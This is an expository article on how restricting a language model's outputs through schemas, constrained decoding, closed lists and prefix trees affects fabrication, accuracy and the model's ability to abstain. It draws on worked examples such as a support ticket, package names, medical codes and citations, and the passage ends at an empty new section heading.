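# Restricting what a language model can answer: effects on fabrication, accuracy and visible uncertainty

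## What it means to restrict a model's answers

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. By default, its answer can take any form, including a paragraph, a list, a question back to the user or an admission of ignorance. Software developers often need a narrower form, such as a completed set of fields or one label from a short list. They can restrict the model through instructions in the prompt, the text the model receives, which make the desired form likely, or they can constrain the generation itself, which makes every other form impossible.

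Developers restrict a model's outputs mainly so that software can process them and testers can grade them. They also hope to keep the model from making things up, but whether this works depends on how the model generates text.

### How a model produces text

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, while in other languages they tend to be smaller. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows only four candidates for the word after "So long and thanks for": "all" with probability .44, "the" with .33, "your" with .15 and "that" with .08. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the text ends. If it picks "all" here, the most likely next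 word is "the", with probability .77.

As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the program usually picks each token at random, with each candidate's chance of selection depending on its probability, because always taking the most probable token tends to produce generic and repetitive text. This randomness is why the same question can get different answers.

A language model answers questions the same way it continues any other text, by predicting the next token. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a well-trained model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it gives "Darwin" a high probability, because its training text contains many questions followed by their answers. This procedure doesn't check the output against the facts, and it still produces a next token when the model lacks the relevant information. "I don't know" is one possible continuation, and it appears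 only if the procedure selects its tokens over those of a definite answer.

### Fabrication

Fabrication is specific content, presented as fact, that neither the input nor the model's knowledge supports. The more common word is hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as a plausible but false statement. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday and states it as fact has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A correct guess would still be a fabrication because it is unsupported, but it would not be a hallucination under OpenAI's definition because it is true. Someone who receives the date cannot tell whether the model knew it or guessed, so it makes sense to ask whether an answer is supported as well as whether it is true.

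It helps to separate three failures because they respond to different remedies. One is naming something that does not exist. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three titles, each with a year, but none was the title of his dissertation.

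A model can also give an answer that exists but is wrong. The same researchers asked a model for Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All are real dates in the requested format, but the true date is in autumn.

The remaining failure is answering when no answer is available because the input lacks the necessary information. Even perfect knowledge of the world would not help the model here. The next part of this section works through an example, a support ticket with no record of what the customer said.

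Restricting the model to a list of real dissertations would rule out invented titles, but a list of all the days in the year wouldn't prevent a wrong birthday, since every wrong date is on it. For the support ticket, a list of possible answers may itself lead the model to give a false one.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models invent birthdays but rarely misspell words. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the model must have seen that particular date. They prove a lower bound on errors for such arbitrary facts. After the first stage of training, the error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, one would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The bound does not cover later training, which can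 change what a model does when it is unsure. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

### Three tools and one support ticket

The ticket comes from *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) built around forms that nobody could fill in honestly. Each of its twenty tickets lists the support channel, the length of the call, the number of earlier contacts, the priority and the customer's plan. Where the customer's words should be, the ticket reads "call audio not transcribed". The model has to report how the customer felt, but nothing in the ticket records this, so any definite answer is a fabrication, even if it happens to be true.

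A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the values each may take. Developers usually write schemas for JSON, a text format that stores information as named fields. Usman's schema for the ticket has fields for the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quote. If the sentiment field accepts only "satisfied", "neutral" and "frustrated", it is a closed-list field, which programmers call an enum.

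A developer can put the schema in the prompt and hope that the model complies, or enforce it with constrained decoding, which OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes. Ordinarily, the program running the model can pick any token in the vocabulary. With constrained decoding, it works out after every token which tokens could still lead to a valid output, and blocks the rest. At the ticket's sentiment field, it allows only tokens that spell one of the three permitted words. The model may have given a high probability to a sentence explaining that the call has no transcript, but blocking sets that probability to zero, leaving only the three words as possible answers.

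A forced choice is a question format in which the model must pick one of the listed answers and cannot decline. It does not require constrained decoding. Jurafsky and Martin show a prompt that asks whether a review is negative or positive, lists the choices as (P) and (N), and ends with an opening parenthesis, so the next token will very probably be one of the two letters. They note that listing the possible answers in the prompt improves performance. A program can also compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" and choose the more probable word, without generating any text.

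Such a comparison always produces a label, even when every label is unlikely. Suppose that, for the ticket, the model gives "frustrated" a probability of 3%, the other two labels 1% each, and the remaining 95% to various ways of saying that the call was not transcribed. The result is "frustrated", with no record of the 95%. Something similar happened in practice. Usman put the schema in the prompt, which left OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 free to object in prose, but the model filled the required sentiment field with "frustrated" for a ticket marked high priority with three earlier contacts. The guess is reasonable, since people who have called three times before are often frustrated. But the database doesn't show that the word was a guess, or that it came from the call history rather than the call itself.

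An escape value is an allowed output, such as null (the standard marker for an empty field) or "insufficient evidence", that lets the model decline to answer within the format. OpenAI's announcement includes a schema for extracting tasks from meeting notes, in which a task's due date and owner may each be null if the notes do not mention them. On the ticket, the developer would add "insufficient evidence" as a fourth option beside the three moods, and the question would no longer be a forced choice. According to *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, every field in an enforced schema must be required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to add null to its permitted types. A schema written without that step has no escape value, and even when there is one, the model may not use it.

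A model that uses an escape value abstains, meaning that it declines to give an answer, though researchers differ on which responses count as abstention. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and includes responses ranging from "I don't know" to refusals because an answer might do harm. It also recognises partial abstention, where the model says that it cannot answer and then offers a guess. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on questions that models should not answer directly, counts expressions of high uncertainty and objections to the question itself as abstention. It does not count an answer to the question as written without sufficient caveats.

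The kind of abstention relevant to invented content is the kind that reflects missing knowledge or evidence. OpenAI's system reports safety refusals through a separate channel, so a program can tell them apart from an empty field. When answers must follow a fixed format, abstention becomes a single value that software can count, but the model can no longer abstain partially. In prose it could reasonably write "probably frustrated, judging by the earlier calls", which it can't do when it must choose from a list of three words.

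### Why people restrict outputs

*We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey that asked professionals at a large technology company where they would want to constrain a model's output. The 51 respondents, over half of them software engineers, described 134 cases. About a quarter (26.1%) called for a standard or custom format, 16.4% for valid JSON, and 23.9% for a choice from a predefined list, such as sorting student answers into right, wrong and uncertain. Only 8.2% concerned keeping the model truthful and grounded in its sources. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because the respondents all worked at one company and already used its prototyping tool, but they suggest that most developers who impose a format do so for reasons other than preventing fabrication.

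People mostly restrict a model's output because another program will read it. A classifier that returns only "Positive" is easy to connect to a database, but an added sentence of explanation may break the code that reads it. Respondents described requesting several responses until one was valid, and writing special code to repair the others. One estimated that restricting the output could save dozens of hours a week. By 2026 the practice was routine, and *The Format Tax* (2026) describes structured output as the default interface between language models and software, while also measuring how much accuracy some models lose by using it.

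Another reason to restrict answers is that it makes them easier to grade. When the answer is a letter from a list, a few lines of code can grade thousands of answers exactly and at almost no cost. Free text needs a human reader or a second language model, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a grading model will sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that five use multiple-choice questions at least in part. Nine of the ten score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so much of what people know about the ability of language models comes from tests of this kind.

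The last reason is that a restriction can make whole classes of error impossible, which instructions cannot do. OpenAI promises that with an enforced schema, developers need not worry about missing fields or invented values where only a fixed list is allowed. This promise covers the output's form but not its content. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models whose output matched the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the individual values wrong. OpenAI also warns in its guide that a model will always try to fit the schema, which can produce hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema.

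### What takes the place of a blocked answer

An escape value is most useful when the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where rain should fall on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

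The effect of any restriction depends on what the model produces in place of a bad answer. Suppose that without a list the model would have called the ticket's customer "furious", a word the closed list blocks. If the transcript exists and shows a mildly annoyed caller, the model may choose "frustrated" instead, which is correct. If there is no transcript, "frustrated" has no more support than "furious" had, but it passes every automatic check. If the list has a fourth option, "insufficient evidence", the model may choose it or ignore it. If the schema is only a request in the prompt, the model may abandon it and explain the problem in prose, as two of Anthropic's Claude models did on Usman's tickets. That response is honest, but the receiving software cannot read it.

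## How constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

Constrained decoding leaves the model unchanged. At each step, the model still scores every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program edits those scores before the sampler picks the next token.

### From a schema to a list of allowed tokens

To find out which tokens to block, the program first turns the format into a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state represents a point in the output and determines which characters may come next. For the sentiment field of the support ticket, the machine starts in a state where the next letter must be "s", "n" or "f", the initials of the three permitted moods. After "f" it moves to a state that accepts only "r", and so on until "frustrated" is complete and only a closing quotation mark can follow.

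A token can contain several characters, so the program runs each token through the machine one character at a time. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) illustrates this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, every token except "A" could begin a number. If the sampler picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" can follow. If it picks "1", the same four tokens remain possible because the number has no decimal point yet.

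Checking the whole vocabulary at every step is slow, since even GPT-2, the small model Willard and Louf tested, has 50,257 tokens. They do the checking in advance. Their program lists the tokens the machine would accept from each state and stores the lists in a table, so during generation it only has to look up the current state. According to *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), a token belongs on the list only if it leads to a "live" state, one from which the output can still reach a valid end.

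JSON objects can be nested inside one another without limit, and a machine with a fixed number of states can't keep track of unlimited nesting. OpenAI therefore converts each schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that lets a part of the output contain other parts of the same kind. In 2024 this preparation took up to ten seconds for a typical new schema and up to a minute for a complex one, and OpenAI then stored the result for reuse. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes a much faster engine that prepares most JSON schemas within a millisecond, and *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) calls the added time during generation negligible for context-free grammars.

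Applying the constraint requires access to the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that OpenAI's service did not provide this access, so outside developers could not use the method on its models. OpenAI began offering constrained decoding itself in August 2024.

### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding allows only tokens that leave a valid way to complete the output, so a finished output always matches the schema. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, a model trained to follow them succeeded 93% of the time, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Anthropic also promises output that matches the schema in its guide to structured outputs.

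The guarantee holds only for outputs that finish. If the text reaches its length limit first, the JSON may be incomplete. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, enforced a JSON format on school maths problems, and their software could read only 88.4% of one small model's outputs. They had capped the model's reasoning at 600 tokens, so the unreadable outputs had probably been cut off. A mask also leaves the model no way to refuse within the format, so OpenAI provides a separate channel for refusals. The sample code in OpenAI's guide checks that channel before reading the fields.

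Constrained decoding also does not guarantee that the values are true. In their demonstration, Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 when the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without the constraint, it wrote that he was born in about 1895 near Paris. When they allowed only "19" followed by two digits, it answered 1952. Both answers are wrong, since he was born in 1928, but the second has the form of a proper database entry. The values can also be meaningless when there is nothing to extract. In the developer forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, the model filled the schema with default values such as 1970.

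### Rescaling and the discarded probability

The program blocks a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which programmers call masking. The remaining probabilities now add up to less than one, so the program divides each of them by their sum. If p is the model's original probability for a token and Z is the sum of p over all the allowed tokens, the new probability q is:

q(token) = p(token) / Z if the token is allowed, and 0 if it is not.

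Z is the share of the original probability that falls on tokens the mask allows. To see what happens to the rest, suppose a model has to label the sentiment of a customer review, each label is a single token, and the developer's list leaves out "unknown".

| Label | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.90 | 0 |
| mixed | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| positive | 0.03 | 0.30 |
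| negative | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Here Z is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10, so each surviving label becomes ten times as probable. Suppose "mixed" is the true label. Without the mask, the model gives the right label 5% of the time, gives a wrong one 5% of the time, and abstains the other 90%. With the mask, it is right 50% of the time and wrong 50% of the time. The mask turns abstentions into answers, but the answers are no more reliable, since half of them are right in both cases.

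As with the ticket's "frustrated", the output doesn't show that a probability of 0.90 was discarded. Storing the probability next to the label doesn't help if the stored figure is the rescaled 0.50, because a model that had given "mixed" 0.50 from the start, and "unknown" none, would leave the same record. Storing Z would distinguish the two cases, because it is 0.10 in the first and 1 in the second. This takes little extra computation, since the model has already produced all the probabilities that go into Z. *AdapTrack* (2025), a decoding method for code, goes back and revises earlier tokens more or less readily depending on how much probability the mask has removed.

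A low Z is ambiguous because the lost probability may have belonged to "unknown" or just to "Mixed" with a capital letter. In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues told four models to classify film reviews with exactly one word, Positive or Negative. Allowing only those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 percentage points for the fourth, which suggests that the models were already following the instruction and the mask removed very little. The researchers then blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". This mask must have removed most of the probability, since the prompt still asked for the blocked words. Accuracy fell by about 6 to 9 points but stayed between 76% and 86%. A low Z here would mostly have reflected the choice of words rather than whether the model could judge the review. A developer who wants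 to use Z to measure uncertainty therefore also needs to know which tokens the mask removed.

### A proof that masking does not lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enforcing a format by masking cannot make a model less accurate, although developers often suspect that it does. They hold fixed the prompt, the format it asks for, and any reasoning the model writes before its answer. They also assume that each question has one correct answer and that the constraint allows it.

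The proof is short. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides each token's probability by the Z of its own step, so for any allowed answer of T tokens:

probability with masking = probability without masking / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by their product cannot lower the probability. Expected accuracy is the probability of producing the correct answer, so it stays the same or rises. It rises if the mask removes a token with nonzero probability at any step on the way to the correct answer. In the example above, it rises from 0.05 to 0.05/0.10, or 0.50. Accuracy also cannot fall when the sampler always takes the most probable token, because if the tokens of the correct answer ranked first before masking, they still rank first afterwards.

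The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the constraint allows the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues consider this usually true in practice, because a schema can enforce the format alone and let the answer field hold any text. They acknowledge exceptions, and a field limited to a closed list can easily exclude the correct answer. Suppose the review in the example does not show how the customer felt, so the correct label is "unknown". The same mask then lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to zero. The constraint in the support ticket example also excludes the correct answer.

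The overall effect depends on how often such cases come up. If the model is calibrated, then of 100 reviews with these probabilities, 90 do not reveal a sentiment, five are mixed, three are positive and two are negative. The model would label about 81 of the 100 correctly without the mask and about four with it. But a tester might well have left the 90 uninformative reviews out of the test because they have no proper label. On the remaining ten, the mask would raise accuracy from about 4% to 38% and look like a clear improvement.

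A schema can also exclude correct answers by accident. Some models in the experiments wrapped their JSON in code-block markers, which many programs accept. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a tester counts such outputs as correct, the schema must permit them for the proof to apply.

Even where its assumptions hold, the proof covers only right answers. Masking also raises the probability of every allowed wrong answer. If the true label in the example were "positive", masking would raise right answers from 3% to 30% and wrong answers from 7% to 70%. Accuracy would be ten times higher, but anyone for whom a wrong label does more harm than a blank would probably prefer the model without masking.

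The condition that the reasoning stays fixed also matters, because developers who impose a format usually change the prompt as well. In tests of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), *The Format Tax* measured an average loss of 3.9 percentage points from asking for a format and 1.6 points from masking. The loss from masking is compatible with the proof because the models wrote their reasoning inside the masked output, where the mask could alter it. In their own experiments on reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues also trace most of the loss to the prompt and the format it asks for.

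### Why masking distorts whole outputs

When an answer takes several tokens, masking can push the model towards an allowed answer that originally had a very low probability. This happens because the formula above divides each answer's probability by its own product of Zs, and these products can differ greatly between answers. In the review example, "mixed", "positive" and "negative" kept their original ratio of 5 to 3 to 2 because every label was a single token with the same Z, but the ratio can change when labels take two tokens.

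Suppose a model has to name the subject of a complaint, and the only allowed answers are "account closed" and "billing error". For the first word, the model gives "account" a probability of 0.60 and "billing" 0.40. After "account", it gives 0.99 to "locked", which is not allowed, and 0.01 to "closed". After "billing", it gives 0.90 to "error" and the remaining 0.10 to words that are not allowed.

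| Output | Without a mask | With masking at each step | Model's probabilities, rescaled over whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| account closed | 0.6% | 60% | 1.6% |
| billing error | 36% | 40% | 98.4% |

At the first step the mask removes nothing, because both words can begin an allowed category. If the sampler picks "account", the mask then blocks "locked", and the probability of "closed" rises from 1% to 100%. If "billing error" is the correct answer, the proof holds, because the probability of that answer rises from 36% to 40%. But "account closed", a wrong answer the model would almost never have given, now appears 60% of the time.

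The last column rescales the probabilities of complete outputs instead of single tokens. It divides the probabilities of the two allowed outputs, 0.006 and 0.36, by their sum. This removes the invalid outputs and leaves the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a constrained model should follow this distribution, and they call the task of sampling from it "grammar-aligned decoding".

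They demonstrated the distortion by asking the model Mixtral for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1. Without constraints, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. Under a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1, 30% did. The sampler picked 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only four more 0s. This result is consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, which assumes a single correct answer that the constraint allows. Here many strings satisfied the prompt, and the grammar ruled out many of them.

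Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, analyze the same grammar for a model that assigns every string equal probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so each should appear with probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

### Attempts to restore the model's preferences

To reach Park and colleagues' target one token at a time, the sampler must multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from that token without constraints. They call this chance expected future grammaticality. In the complaint example, it is 0.01 after "account" and 0.90 after "billing", so the two words get weights of 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 and 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, as before. Ordinary masking in effect treats any chance above zero as 1.

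Computing this chance exactly is not feasible for a real model, because it would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Rejection sampling avoids this by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs until a valid one appears. This gives exactly the right distribution but can take a very long time when valid outputs are rare. In the complaint example, roughly one attempt in three would succeed, while a long program in an unfamiliar format might almost never come out valid.

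Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, begins as ordinary masking and is updated after each output. It records how much probability the mask removed along the way and lowers its estimates for beginnings that the model would mostly continue into invalid outputs. They prove that the estimates eventually become exact, but on some problems the output distribution had barely moved towards the target after 2,000 samples. The effect on correctness was mixed, because matching the model's own distribution more closely helps only if the model gives correct outputs higher probability. On one task, writing a short program to combine names, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and ordinary masking produced 12. On another, extracting initials, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363.

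Özgü and colleagues make the correction much faster with SHIM, a method that trains a small separate model to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the current position in the grammar and the candidate token. Training takes 1,000 unconstrained samples for each grammar and at most five minutes of fitting. On 14 grammars for a formal logic task, SHIM's outputs were on average four to five times closer to the target distribution than those of ordinary masking, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Its faster version took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. Results were less consistent on database queries, where ordinary masking remained closest to the target for one of the four queries. These comparisons measure faithfulness to the model's own distribution and don't show whether the answers were more often correct.

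The distortion also occurs in speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens and a larger one check them together. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that when a common class of these systems enforces a grammar, it follows the step-by-step masked probabilities instead of the target distribution.

None of these corrections can recover an answer that the schema excludes. In the review example, where each label is one token, grammar-aligned decoding gives "mixed" a probability of 0.50, "positive" 0.30 and "negative" 0.20, the same as ordinary masking. The model assigned 0.90 to "unknown", but it can return that answer only if "unknown" is added to the list.

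## Restricting answers to items known to exist

A closed list helps most when it contains every existing item of some kind and nothing else. Registries of software packages, medical classifications and catalogues of published papers come close. A model that can write only names from such a list cannot invent one, and the mask blocks only names that would have been wrong anyway. By contrast, the list of three moods for the support ticket also blocked the honest answer.

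A system limited to existing items can still choose the wrong one. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes a system that assigns codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, to medical records. The system rejects any code outside the official codebook, so it never assigns one that does not exist. However, it can assign a valid code for a condition the patient does not have, and according to the paper, no automated system fully prevents this.

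### Writing only names on the list

The usual tool is a prefix tree, or trie, which stores a list so that names with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose the list has four Python packages: google-auth, google-auth-oauthlib, protobuf and requests. If the model's tokens divide the names as shown here, the whole tree fits in a small table.

| Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | "google-", "protobuf" or "requests" |
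| google- | "auth" |
| google-auth | "-oauthlib" or the end of the name |
| google-auth-oauthlib | the end of the name |
| protobuf | the end of the name |
| requests | the end of the name |

At each step, the program looks up the text so far and masks every token that the tree does not list next. After "google-auth" the model may stop or continue, because this is both a complete name and the beginning of a longer one. It can't stop after "google-", which is not a package. It also can't write "google-protobuf", because no branch joins the two parts, although both appear in the tree. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this name as one that a model might invent for Protocol Buffers, a data format whose package is called "protobuf".

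De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, introduced the method for finding entries in a knowledge base. Their system, GENRE, reads a passage with one name marked and writes the title of the matching Wikipedia article. The tree for about 6 million titles takes up about 600 megabytes. Titles average six tokens, so the model needs about six steps however long the list is.

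Without a tree to limit its answers, GENRE had an F1 score of 79.6 on six standard datasets. F1 combines the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers found. Limiting GENRE to Wikipedia titles raised the score to 85.1, and limiting it further to a short list of candidates for each name raised it to 88.8. Ruling out nonexistent titles therefore added 5.5 points, and having fewer real titles to confuse added the other 3.7.

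GENRE also avoids much of the distortion that masking can cause in longer answers. It extends about ten partial titles at a time and does not rescale the probabilities after masking. Each finished title keeps the probability the model originally gave it, so a title that starts with likely words but ends in a very unlikely one ranks low. De Cao and colleagues tried rescaling and found it less effective.

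Accuracy also depends on how the items on the list are written. When the researchers trained GENRE to write numerical identifiers instead of titles, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 88.8% to 68.5%. Medical codes pose the same problem because they look little like the language that models learn from. *Explainable ICD Coding via Entity Linking* (2025) avoids this by having the model write a code's title. *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives every code a new identifier, so that codes with related meanings begin with the same tokens. F1 rose by 1.3 to 8.0 points in tests of four small models on two sets of hospital records, even though the models could write only valid codes under either scheme.

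### What the restriction removes

Invented package names are a security risk. Models tend to invent the same names repeatedly, so an attacker can register one of them, fill the package with malicious code and wait for someone to install it. Liu and colleagues built their restriction from the 706,618 names on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. The restriction applies only when the model is writing a package name in an installation command.

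Five open-weight models were given coding requests designed to provoke invented packages. Between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages they recommended did not exist, depending on the model. Restricting recommendations to packages known to exist eliminated the invented ones, but responses took 7% to 28% longer. Other remedies reduced invented packages without eliminating them. For DeepSeek-Coder, the model with the highest rate, putting the names of real packages in the prompt lowered the rate from 8.39% to 5.77%, and asking the model to check its own answer lowered it to 7.55%. On a different set of requests, retraining the same model on examples free of invented packages cut the rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the share of programming problems it solved fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

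The zero follows from how the method works and doesn't show that the packages suited the task. Liu and colleagues note that a valid package may still be incompatible with the rest of a program, and they left tests of complete programs to later work.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*. What exists in a program depends on the code written so far, so a fixed list can't cover it. Their system tracks which variables and functions the program has declared and what type of value each one holds. If the program needs text and the model has just written the name of a variable that holds a number, the system lets the model add a conversion to text but not use the number unconverted.

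The researchers tested six open-weight models on two sets of programming problems in TypeScript, a language that checks types before a program runs. The number of programs that failed this check or otherwise did not compile fell by 74.8% on one set and 56.0% on the other. Preventing only syntax errors would have removed at most 9.0% and 4.8% of these failures. However, the share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of only 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on the first set, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

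The gain was small partly because good models rarely made these errors. Only 17 of Qwen2.5 32B's 636 programs did not compile. Another reason is that a repaired program may still do the wrong thing. Of this model's 21 programs that compiled only with the restriction, 15 also passed their tests. The other six used only functions and variables that exist but still gave wrong results.

### Real items that are wrong

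The tree can lead a model to the wrong item, just as masking produced "account closed" in the complaint example. In the example with four packages, a model that is about to write "google-protobuf" starts with "google-". The tree blocks "protobuf", so the model has to continue with "auth". It produces google-auth, a real package for logging in to Google's services, which has nothing to do with the request.

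*AdapTrack* gives an example of this. A model had to complete a line of code that calculates the rank of a matrix using version 2.0 of the PyTorch software library. It gave 57.44% of its probability to matrix_rank, which this version no longer has, and 19.21% to the replacement, linalg.matrix_rank. A different function, matrix_power, got 0.20%. With masking, matrix_power rose to 57.70% and became the most likely answer, because the model had already written "matrix_" by the time the mask blocked "rank". Revising the first word, as *AdapTrack* does, lowers the probability of starting with "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. On real code from GitHub that used renamed functions, this improved accuracy by up to 38.93% over ordinary masking.

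Models also choose wrong items without being pushed towards them. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied questions whose answers lie in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a person and their place of birth. For each question, their program collects the paths of up to two links that start from anything named in the question, and puts them in a prefix tree. A small model trained for the task writes ten of these paths, each with a possible answer. A second model, which the tree does not restrict, reads them and gives the final answer.

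The system answered about as many questions correctly without the tree as with it on a set of 3,531 complex questions. Every path it gave with the tree exists in the graph, but without the tree, only 48.1% of its correct answers came with such a path. In one example, the unrestricted model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama.

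A real path could still be irrelevant to the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system followed a real path to Queensland, where she held office, and missed the correct answer, South Brisbane. With ChatGPT as the second model, 61.1% of the answers it gave to the complex questions were right.

Choosing the right paths mattered far more than ensuring that they existed. On a simpler set of questions, the system found a correct answer 93% of the time when a trained model chose the paths, but 28% of the time when an untrained model of the same size chose them under the same tree. ChatGPT found a correct answer 59% of the time without the graph, so it did much worse with real but badly chosen evidence than with none.

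In medical coding, too, a valid code can be wrong for the patient. On a set of hospital records with 16,155 different codes, between 58% and 61% of the codes that Cheng and colleagues' models assigned matched the patient's record. The rest were valid codes that did not belong there. For example, I50.21 stands for acute systolic heart failure and I50.31 for acute diastolic heart failure, so one wrong digit can record the wrong diagnosis with a code that is still valid.

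### Why these errors are harder to spot

Software can find an invented item by looking it up, but someone has to know the right item or read the source to notice a real item in the wrong place. As models improve, more of the remaining errors are real items in the wrong place, even without a prefix tree. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) tested 33 models and found that putting search results in the prompt brought invalid codes close to zero in most of them.

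In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave unsolved biomedical questions to AI agents, which are models that can search databases and use other tools, and checked the 4,863 citations in their answers. Only 0.7% had an identifier that led nowhere. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim when one language model graded them, and 10.6% when a second did. Restricting the agents to real identifiers would therefore have removed about 34 bad citations and left between about 510 and 770.

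In one answer, an agent wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, but the real article it cited was an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial. A reader who looks up the article's identifier finds a published paper, instead of finding nothing and becoming suspicious, as with an invented identifier. Jeong hypothesizes that such citations may be more dangerous than obvious fabrications.

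A developer can shorten the list to the documents that a search has just returned. The model then cannot cite papers that the search did not find, but it can still cite a retrieved paper for a claim that the paper does not support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes earlier work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model can cite a passage whether or not its statement came from there, so a properly formed citation does not prove that the model used the source.

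It also matters how much of a citation the list covers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes references in published papers that combine an invented title and invented authors with the identifier of an unrelated paper. A tree that covers only identifiers would let such references through. A model with access to a database may still corrupt the details while processing the search results, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026). It is safer to have the model write only the identifier and let ordinary software copy the title and authors from the database. Readers can then at least see from the title if the paper doesn't match the claim.

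Quotations need a different index because they can begin anywhere in a document, and a prefix tree of names only matches from the start of each name. *RetroLLM* (2024) and *LegalSearchLM* (2025), two systems that find evidence by generating it, use a compressed full-text index called an FM-index. Given the words the model has written so far, the index lists the words that follow them somewhere in the collection, so the model can write only passages that occur there. But an exact quotation can still change the original meaning. From the sentence "There is no evidence that the drug reduced mortality", a model could quote "the drug reduced mortality".

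### When the list is incomplete or out of date

If the correct answer is missing from the list, the model must give a wrong one unless it can decline. Luo and colleagues asked who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*. Their graph did not include the actor, William Roache, and the system answered "Ken Barlow".

Real knowledge graphs often lack facts that a question needs, according to *MissDiag* (2026), a method for testing how systems cope with such gaps. In *Explore-over-Graph* (2026), a method for recovering missing links kept its advantage with several language models, which suggests that a stronger model alone does not make up for the gaps.

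A longer list can lower performance because it gives the model more wrong items to choose from. When Luo and colleagues allowed paths of three or four links, which reach more possible answers, performance fell. With a limit of two links, F1 was 62.4 on complex questions that needed two links and 43.8 on those that needed three or more, although questions that need more links are also harder in other ways.

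Lists that are merely out of date are easier to fix, since nobody has to retrain the model. De Cao and colleagues added 50 Wikipedia articles newer than GENRE's training data, giving the model only their titles, and it correctly identified 33. Liu and colleagues needed about four seconds to rebuild their index of some 700,000 package names, so a developer could easily rebuild it every day.

Frequent updates have a drawback when anyone can add to the list. Once an attacker registers an invented package name, the next copy of the registry will include it, and the restriction will permit the package it was meant to block. A company can use its own list of approved packages instead, but that list will leave out many legitimate packages, and the model will have to substitute others.

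## Keeping the reasoning intact when the format is fixed

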